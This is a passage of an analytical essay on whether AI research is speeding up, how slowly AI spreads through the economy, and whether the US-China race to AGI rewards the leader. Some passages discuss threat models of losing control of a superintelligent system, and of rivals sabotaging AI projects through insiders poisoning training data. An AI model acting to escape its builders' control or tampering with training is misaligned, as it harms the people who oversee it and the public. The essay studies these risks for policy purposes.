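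Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could say where it had relied on redacted material but not what the material was. The conclusion therefore deserves more weight than a company's own claim but less than a published experiment.

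Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the rate of AI progress would mean speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better models come partly from growth in training computation, which has not sped up, so for progress to double, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Improving methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, it must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times.

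Anthropic's staff gave METR a similar number. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. For that to be true of their old work, AI would have to save them at least 11 of every 12 hours it took. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. One researcher told the team that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and now they try many more. Someone who now runs twelve experiments instead of only the most promising one has not done twelve times as much research, because the other eleven were less promising.

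The same problem affects a calculation by Kwa (2026), another METR researcher. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argued that researchers' output had therefore at least doubled, if a line of code was worth as much as before. Some colleagues at METR disagree. A comment under Kwa's post gives the example of a researcher who spent half the day on work that code can't replace. For that researcher, faster coding could at most double the amount of code worth writing. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers are using code in place of other work, such as thinking an idea through before trying it, or that much of the new code is worth less.

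What does any of this say about r? Not much yet. A company could double its pace once by giving its staff a very good tool, even if r were 0.5 and the gains then petered out. Cotra writes in the essay's subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That is a more worrying finding than the doubling itself, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

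### Longer tasks and a larger share

Later in November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report on what AI can do rather than on how fast a company is moving. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. The report found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

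The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

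Doubling every 3.6 months is extremely fast, but the model predicts a constant doubling time when r is 1. In an explosion, doubling times would keep getting shorter. METR's earlier chart already showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The slight change since then is poor evidence of an explosion, although this comparison leaves out any models that companies have kept to themselves.

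The new tests also show what people still contribute. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. It is much harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. If that judgement is the last 5% of the job left to people, the work can speed up by at most 20 times, however long the models' time horizons become.

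Anthropic has tried to measure the share directly. It estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led, so 26% can't be treated as the share that was fully automated. If Claude had done that share without help and the rest of the work had gone on as before, the company could have worked at most 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still led.

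Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of these data by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This could happen, but the curve mostly records Claude taking on the tasks that were easiest to hand over, so it contains little information about the hardest ones.

OpenAI's figures are more sobering. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Its November measurements show that the intern's performance is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*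 (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

Using data from OpenAI and Google, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that the companies' agents could do internal tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively, with 80% success. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. Everyday work is messier than a benchmark, so a large gap is believable. But as Naam discusses, an 80% standard is harsh if many real requests are vague or impossible. Even a perfect worker would miss it if more than a fifth of the requests were impossible. The comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that apply benchmark results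 directly to office work. It is a weaker reason to think that research isn't speeding up, since an agent that fails often can still save a lot of time if its failures are quick to spot.

### Why the economy would move more slowly

Even if AI research took off, hospitals, factories and tax offices would not change at the same speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes AGI much less dramatic. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that a new ability affects the economy only after companies have built products around it, staff have learned to use them, and organisations and laws have adjusted. This process took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. They also expect the slowest sectors to hold back long-run growth, which is the same share arithmetic applied to a whole economy.

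Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give some examples. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would overtake them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, since this growth doesn't seem to be due to radiologists still beating AI at some identifiable task. If so, even AI that could do every identifiable task in a job would not replace the worker at once.

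Programming is the fairest place to test this argument, because programmers took up AI early and have few machines to replace. Two studies from 2026 point in different directions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

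The second result is roughly what we would expect if coding had been about a third of the work of releasing software and the rest (deciding what to build, testing it, persuading colleagues) had continued at its old pace. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but only about the AI of 2026, which still leaves that other work to people. Such studies are also getting harder to run. In METR's (2026) study of programmers, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were keeping some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed cases where AI helped most, and probably underestimated its effect.

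*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts much of what they say about slow institutions but argues that slow adoption by hospitals, for example, is evidence about hospitals, not about AI. The reply is right that a technology can spread slowly and still end up changing everything. But a finance minister who wants to know whether tax receipts will collapse next year needs to know how quickly institutions will adopt AI, and on that question Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument.

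Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker inside an AI company. Anthropic doesn't have to persuade a cautious customer to adopt Claude, retrain a reluctant workforce or wait for a regulator to approve a new way of writing code. Its staff can use a model months before the public does, and can use models that are never released. AI could therefore take decades to spread through the economy but only weeks to spread within the AI industry, which can use it to build better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this feedback loop would accelerate out of control, because data, computing power and good ideas are limited. But they admit that they could be wrong, and they want early warning systems for it.

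### AGI or automated research?

If a sharp change comes, the most likely cause is the automation of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this could happen well before or well after AGI.

There are good reasons to expect automated research to come first. The work happens on computers, a machine can check many of the results, and the companies that train the models want this ability more than almost any other. A model's poor long-term memory also matters less when the model can search a complete record of every experiment the company has run.

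But automated research could also come after AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults could not run a research programme at Anthropic. A system might match them at everything and still lack the judgement to choose which expensive experiment to try next, which is where METR's tests found models weakest. The order depends on the definition of AGI. Chen and colleagues think AGI as they define it is already here, so automated research can only come after it. Under the strict definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, automated research will probably come first, because a single persistent weakness in any area is enough to delay AGI.

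Research could also speed up substantially before AI has fully automated it, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking. By November METR thought this was happening, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. People at Anthropic were still choosing the research directions. If the arithmetic of shares holds and experiments don't become the limit, the fastest acceleration is still to come.

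How sudden the change would feel depends on who has to respond. If r were 1.2 and the first doubling took six months, software would become a thousand times better in about three years. Researchers would see their work speed up a little each quarter. A government would need about the same three years to negotiate a treaty. The early progress would also happen inside a few companies, using models that the public had never seen and that might still fail at something an eight-year-old can do.

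## Would the first to reach AGI keep the advantage?

If a few companies made their software a thousand times better while governments were still negotiating, it would matter a great deal which companies they were and which country they were in. People who want the United States to race think it would matter more than anything else.

### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner sets out the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He starts with military power, arguing that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than any person, and would get through decades of weapons research in a few years. He uses the Gulf War to show how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers and had plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition,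 whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find its submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles before it fired them. A lead of a few months might suffice if the intelligence explosion were fast enough.

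His next premise is that China could win. It can make good enough chips, it builds power stations much faster than the United States, and it could steal the algorithms or even the finished model. He also thinks a Chinese victory might be permanent. Past dictators had to fear coups and uprisings, but a robot army and police force would never mutiny.

Aschenbrenner argues that a treaty would not solve the problem because countries would have too much to gain by cheating. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. With superintelligence, a secret lead of even a few months could be decisive. He therefore wants the United States to get there first and by a wide margin. A two-year lead, unlike a two-month one, would let a country stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence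 explosion to make sure its systems were under control.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it, recommended a similar policy with much less argument. The first recommendation in its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) is that Congress establish and fund a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to race to AGI. AI and data-centre companies would get multiyear contracts, and their supplies would get the top priority rating in defence procurement. The Commission reasons that a country can shift the balance of power its way by leading in important technologies, especially those that reward the first mover. But the summary doesn't explain why AGI is one of those technologies. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. That may well be true,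 but the first country to exploit a technology is often not the first to invent it.

Anyone who accepts the Commission's definition of AGI also accepts that reaching AGI means reaching superintelligence. The definition describes AGI as at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but then adds that it would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is superintelligence.

### Bombs and bombers

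In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that being first to develop a technology usually doesn't give a country a lasting advantage. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his lead didn't change the balance of power, and every developed country now has electricity. The same is true of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, and there was no slightly worse version that could destroy half a city. Stealth bombers are more like cars, because when the United States built them, its enemies still had planes that were somewhat easier to see.

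Alexander thinks AI is normally like the bomber, because a country two years behind still has a model, though a worse one. AI would be like the atomic bomb only if, past some critical point, it improved itself so fast that a six-month lead turned into fusion power and starships overnight. Alexander doubts this will happen while computing power is often the limit. Everyone he knows who does expect it thinks it would end in disaster, because nobody would have time to fix the AI at one level before it reached the next. He complains that many people are inconsistent in dismissing the danger because AI is just another technology, then refusing any delay because the country must win the race.

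The distinction is useful, but the Gulf War shows that it needs amending. Iraq had tanks, aircraft and radar, but they were worse than the coalition's, and it lost. A lead in a bomber-like technology can be decisive if it is large enough, which depends on how many years of ordinary progress the lead represents.

If the leader needs a 20-year technology gap, like the one in the Gulf War, a six-month head start would be enough only if its weapons technology advanced at 40 times the normal rate. Aschenbrenner forecasts a century of military progress in less than a decade, or a little over ten times the normal rate. At ten times the normal rate, a two-year lead would produce the 20-year gap. A six-month lead would produce a five-year gap, and armies have often fought opponents whose equipment was five years newer. These figures also assume that factories can build new weapons as fast as the AI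 designs them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to make this possible, but the robots would have to be built first.

### What six months is worth

The same kind of calculation works for AI itself. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, they would grow about 3.2-fold in six months (6 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.7 doublings, and 2^1.7 ≈ 3.2).

| Lead | How many times longer the leader's horizon is | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
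|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.6 | 17 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 4.8 hours |
| 2 years | about 100 | 16 minutes |

With a six-month lead, the leader's model can handle a task that would take a skilled person more than three working days, while the follower's can handle one that takes a day. That lead would win many customers, but it seems unlikely to win a war, because the follower can split long jobs into shorter ones, put people on the difficult parts, and reach the leader's present ability in six months. The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants is different because the leader's model could handle 27-hour tasks and the follower's only 16-minute ones, which would make them almost different technologies.

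However, an average can hide abilities that a country either has or lacks. For example, a model that can almost break into a well-defended network is of little use to an attacker. In such cases, a lead of a few months could give one country an ability that the follower lacks until it catches up.

So a modest lead gives its holder time to act, and whether the advantage lasts depends on how the holder uses that time. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that the only lasting way to win a military race is to make sure the loser can never compete again, by conquering it, wrecking its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who talk of winning should say whether they mean this. The history of the nuclear bomb suggests that the country in the lead may not be willing to go that far. The United States was the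 only nuclear power for four years, and it didn't use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

Armed forces are also slow to use the AI available to them. According to Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, certifying a model for national security work in the United States can take more than 12 months, and reports suggest that American forces planned operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. A six-month lead in developing AI gives little military advantage if the armed forces are using models that are 20 months old. Aschenbrenner would answer that the first superintelligent hackers might shut down a rival's forces before being widely deployed. That is possible, but a government would have to start a war with a weapon it had barely tested.

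### How leads have eroded

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But as Arbel and Tokson explain, the release settled the most important question, whether the approach would work on a large scale, so rivals no longer had to gamble on it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach successfully.

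Knowledge also reaches rivals in other ways. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Developers can also train their models on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation. DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

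Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and skills that engineers can only learn on the job, whereas ideas in AI spread through papers, products and job offers. Aschenbrenner largely agrees that AI ideas spread easily. He thinks somebody could pass on the key algorithms in a one-hour call, so he wants much tighter security.

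R1, the most common example, makes catching up look easier than it usually is. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks to compare the leading closed models with models that anyone can download, which include most of China's best. The gap was smallest when R1 came out.

Other estimates of the American lead over China vary widely:

- Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14.
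- In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.
- Graylin, writing that spring, put the gap at two to three months.
- In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the lowest on record.
- In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that it could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

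Part of the variation comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for. Stating the gap as a percentage is also misleading. Epoch AI reports that the best open models have been about 8 points behind on its index since January 2026. GPT-5 scores 150 on that index, so the gap is only about 5%, but 8 points is also roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the open models took four months to cover it.

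Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much the answer depends on the task. When it came out in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it well behind on offensive hacking and unable to manage the hardest levels. The American tester, CAISI, based its cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so that result is less precise than it sounds. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, is a possible reason for the weakness. This would make sense if American models refuse to write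 attacks, since a rival would then have no such answers to train on.

The lead seems to be about four to nine months, with no clear trend. But all these tests compare released models. A company that kept its best model private would give rivals nothing to distil and no proof that its new method worked, and its real lead could be longer than outsiders knew. If automated research ever takes off, the leader will have a strong reason to withhold its best model. Past catch-up is therefore weaker evidence about whether rivals would catch up then, which is the case racers care about most.

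Companies are even closer to each other than countries are. Graylin cites data from Cursor, a coding tool, in which the most-used model changed nearly every month in 2025. The first company to reach AGI would probably have another American company just behind it, so the United States could easily win the race without the winning company keeping its lead.

### If the AI improves itself

Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI is the best argument for a lasting lead. But they argue that the lead would last only if growth were exponential, which they doubt. Returns in technology usually diminish, and progress eventually runs into limits on chips and electricity, where China may have the advantage. Rivals would catch up soon after their own AI began improving itself.

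They concede slightly too much here. Ordinary exponential growth would not widen a lead. If two developers double their software's quality every six months and one started six months earlier, that developer's software will always be twice as good. The gap grows only if the doubling time shrinks. The model of automated research in the previous section shows how much difference this makes. Suppose both developers follow the same path, the first doubling takes six months, and neither copies the other.

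| Months since the leader began | Leader's advantage if r = 0.5 | If r = 1 | If r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 12 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.9 times |
| 18 | 1.3 times | 2 times | 12 times |
| 20 | 1.3 times | 2 times | about 180 times |

With r at 2, the two developers look like ordinary competitors for a year, and then the second suddenly can't compete, even though it has made no mistakes. With r at 1.2, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, the leader's advantage would still be only about fivefold after three years. Since nobody knows what r is, or how long it would stay high, Arbel and Tokson can't rule out the racers' scenario. But that scenario requires the intelligence explosion to be steep, and it requires that nobody copy or steal the leader's advances before the last few months.

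Even then, the software would eventually approach its limits, and the follower would begin to catch up. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use its short period of superiority against its rivals.

### Is racing self-defeating?

Suppose the steep explosion is real. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take as given the racers' premises that superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, put survival first and know what is at stake. They then ask what else follows from these premises.

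If the first to reach AGI would keep the advantage, China knows that too. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the other side's data centres before the project is finished. Secrecy won't prevent this, because a project on that scale is very hard to hide. Spying could make an attack unnecessary by letting the rival keep up, but then the leader would have gained nothing by racing.

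A system able to overpower every army could also overpower the country that built it, if its builders lost control. The military advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, which would leave the builders the least time to develop methods of control.

The last danger is that whoever controls the system, whether a company, a project director or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners. They could use it to end democracy in a country that had won the race in order to protect it.

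Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. They reject the view that it is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

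Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p, while racing is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that even far from perfect inspections could be good enough.

The result depends on the payoff of 2 for winning alone, which is low because Katzke and Futerman think that winning alone brings war, loss of control or tyranny. If winning alone were worth 9, p would have to exceed 50%. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner surely thinks it is worth more than 10, since he expects a winning alliance of democracies to make the world safe. The disagreement about treaties comes mostly from different estimates of this payoff.

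Inspection also looks harder now than Katzke and Futerman hoped. They argue that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI, and that a country could open the project to inspection without exposing much else because it would not yet be part of the economy. But the fastest known acceleration of AI research is at Anthropic, which sells its models to ordinary businesses. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the models running there are answering customers or designing their successors.

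Rational governments might still need persuading to see the game this way. Both the United States and China had expressed concern about AI's risks by mid-September 2026, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). A week later, Trump still described AI to the UN as a contest to be won.

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the comparison more directly in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). They ask whether racing serves a powerful country's own interests, leaving aside the rest of humanity. They think racers underestimate the chance of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and overestimate the prize, because it is doubtful that the winner could dominate the losers completely. They also think racers ignore alternatives such as cooperation, perhaps backed by careful deterrence, which would bring most of the benefits of AGI at much less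 risk.

That last point is the strongest, because racers often argue as if the only alternative to winning were losing. But it depends on how likely cooperation is to succeed, and Aschenbrenner thinks the chance is slim. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a country that saw a 10% chance of losing control if it built superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China would build it otherwise, would build it. If inspections brought the 20% down to 5%, the country would hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Dung and Aguirre both contributed to that paper, so it isn't quite independent support.

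In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre objects that racers assume AGI will obey the state that builds it and will give power to whichever society has the most of it, and that both assumptions are probably false. If he is right, the first to reach AGI never gains an advantage to keep. His argument is much more convincing for superintelligence than for a system only as good as a competent person, which its owners could watch, restrict and switch off. It is therefore strongest in the steep explosion, which is also the only case in which a short lead would be decisive.

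Racers make the serious counterargument that if control is the problem, the leader should be a country that cares about it and has enough time to work on it. But Aschenbrenner's own figures make this argument hard to rely on. He calls two years a healthy lead and suggests the leader might need to stop for six months. A six-month stop would use up most or all of a four-to-nine-month lead. By his standards, the United States is already in something close to the tight race he warns against.

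### Would rivals let the leader finish?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that if automated research went fast enough, the leader's advantage could last for years or indefinitely. This is the premise that the case for racing needs most, but it is also why they expect rivals to prevent such an advantage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

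A rival would begin with spying. It could then bribe or blackmail an insider to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade the training, as the Stuxnet virus damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or cooling system and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Burying the data centre would not help much. Construction would take three to five times as long, the project would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are scathing about the Commission's proposal for this reason. They describe a desert compound visible to any satellite and ask why China would wait for it to succeed.

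This kind of deterrence is weaker than nuclear deterrence in one respect, because a missile launch is easy to recognise but nobody has agreed on what a bid for superintelligence looks like. The decisive work might happen inside a company's ordinary data centres. A rival could wait for proof until it was too late, or act on suspicion and start a war over an ordinary AI product. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from.

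A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that deterrence breaks down when the prize is large enough. Neither side starts a nuclear war because neither would win it, but if the first to deploy AGI wins everything, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. The winner would take the whole prize but share the risk of extinction with everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer that sabotage is meant to stop the project well before anyone can launch it. This works only if rivals can see how far along the project is, which is why they want transparency about data centres and a clear understanding of what would provoke an attack.

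Aschenbrenner expects attempts at sabotage too. He proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept American rules for the technology, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and stay out of China's affairs. But China would then have the most reason to attack, and it would have to trust a promise that the United States no longer needed to keep. The same deal would be easier to trust now, while China can still retaliate if the United States breaks it.

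## Are governments and companies all in the same race?

Whether the United States should race China or offer it a deal depends partly on what China is trying to build. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2026 that American policy had rested for decades on the assumption that China was "essentially running the same race", a few steps behind. The race frame applies this assumption to AI and extends it to companies, with AGI as the finish line for everyone.

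### What China is building

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, argues in *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026) that Chinese developers mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into machines, rather than on reaching superintelligence.

Efficiency means getting more out of fewer chips. Some Chinese models do this by using only part of their network for each piece of text, and others by storing their numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory they need. Adoption means giving models away so that developers everywhere build on them. Developers have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese firms are also putting AI into cars, delivery drones, humanoid robots and phones that can operate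 apps to order dinner.

A month later Chan told a committee of the House of Representatives that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Chan's testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), compares Alibaba's plan to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. On average, each of the four planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. Chan says China does have something like a Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to make chips without foreign help.

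Chan gives two reasons for China's approach. Chinese companies can't get enough chips or money to copy the American approach, and the government wants AI in factories, hospitals and schools. If the shortages were the only reason, China would join the race to AGI as soon as it could. The best evidence that the government's goals also matter is that when the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports of it to protect its own chipmakers. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two years would probably have bought every chip it could, although it might also have feared depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

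A country can aim to spread AI without succeeding. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares three surveys that conflict on whether AI is used more widely in China or America. In one from 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65% of American ones. A McKinsey survey in 2025 found the two regions almost level, while Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4% of Chinese. China has a much clearer lead in factory robots, with about 2 million in operation in 2024, compared with 394,000 in America.

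### Is AGI a Chinese goal?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Its top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. Most of the government's influential advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

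Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) adds evidence from state plans. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like electricity than a new kind of mind. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt on the American model would require. These sources overlap, however, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored the research behind the Transformer article, which also quotes Chan.

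Researchers at CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reach a different conclusion. They agree that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but say that it has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. China is funding several routes at once:

- large models like DeepSeek's
- AI inspired by the brain
- systems that connect brains to computers
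- "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world, for example through a robot

Several prominent Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the likeliest route to an early form of AGI.

If they are right, a factory full of robots is ambiguous evidence. Chan counts the robots as part of a different race, but they could also be collecting experience that AGI will learn from. The absence of a giant state computing project is ambiguous too, because it is evidence only against the state taking the American route to AGI. But CSET's commentary gives no budgets, so it can't show whether AGI is a national priority or one of many research subjects that a large state pays for. On the available evidence, the second seems more likely.

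The wording of state plans is weak evidence. The White House's AI plan doesn't mention AGI either. Judged by official documents alone, China has shown slightly more interest in AGI than the United States. The two countries differ much more in how much their companies are spending.

Official Chinese statements from the second half of 2026 are still mostly about adoption. In July the country's economic planners and other departments published a plan for international AI cooperation. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists the plan's eight areas, which include data, computing power, talent and ethics but not AGI. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that in August a vice minister of industry said China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards and largely integrated AI across its industrial chain, from design to maintenance. A September plan for the software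 industry aims to extend AI coding tools and platforms to more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026). A secret project would not appear in public plans, but one on the necessary scale would be hard to hide.

### Five contests and a marathon

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND accept that the United States and China are competing. But in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they write that the two countries are competing in at least five ways, and that the race to AGI is only the first. The table sets out their view of each contest and what it would imply, taken alone, for selling advanced chips to China. Kahl and Mitre call for strict export controls in the AGI race; the other entries in the last column are inferences.

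| Contest | Position of the United States | Sell advanced chips to China? |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the most capable AI | Narrowly ahead | No, because Chinese developers are short of computing power |
| Use AI in the armed forces and intelligence | Slow to buy and adopt new models | Not to the military, but faster American procurement matters more |
| Use AI across the economy | Strong in software, behind in manufacturing | Sales could help Chinese industry, but American investment in factories matters more |
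| Supply the world's AI infrastructure | Strong in rich countries, weak in poorer ones | Perhaps, if sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology |
| Avoid a race to the bottom on safety | In danger, like China | Perhaps, if sales make cooperation easier |

A country could win the first contest and lose the third, so asking who is ahead in AI overall makes little sense. In a later Foreign Affairs essay, *The Myth of the AI Race* (QOSHE, 2026), Kahl predicts that neither the United States nor China will win outright. He expects American firms to keep their lead in the most advanced services, with about 70% of the world's AI computing power to China's 10%, while Chinese firms spread cheaper models and put AI into machines.

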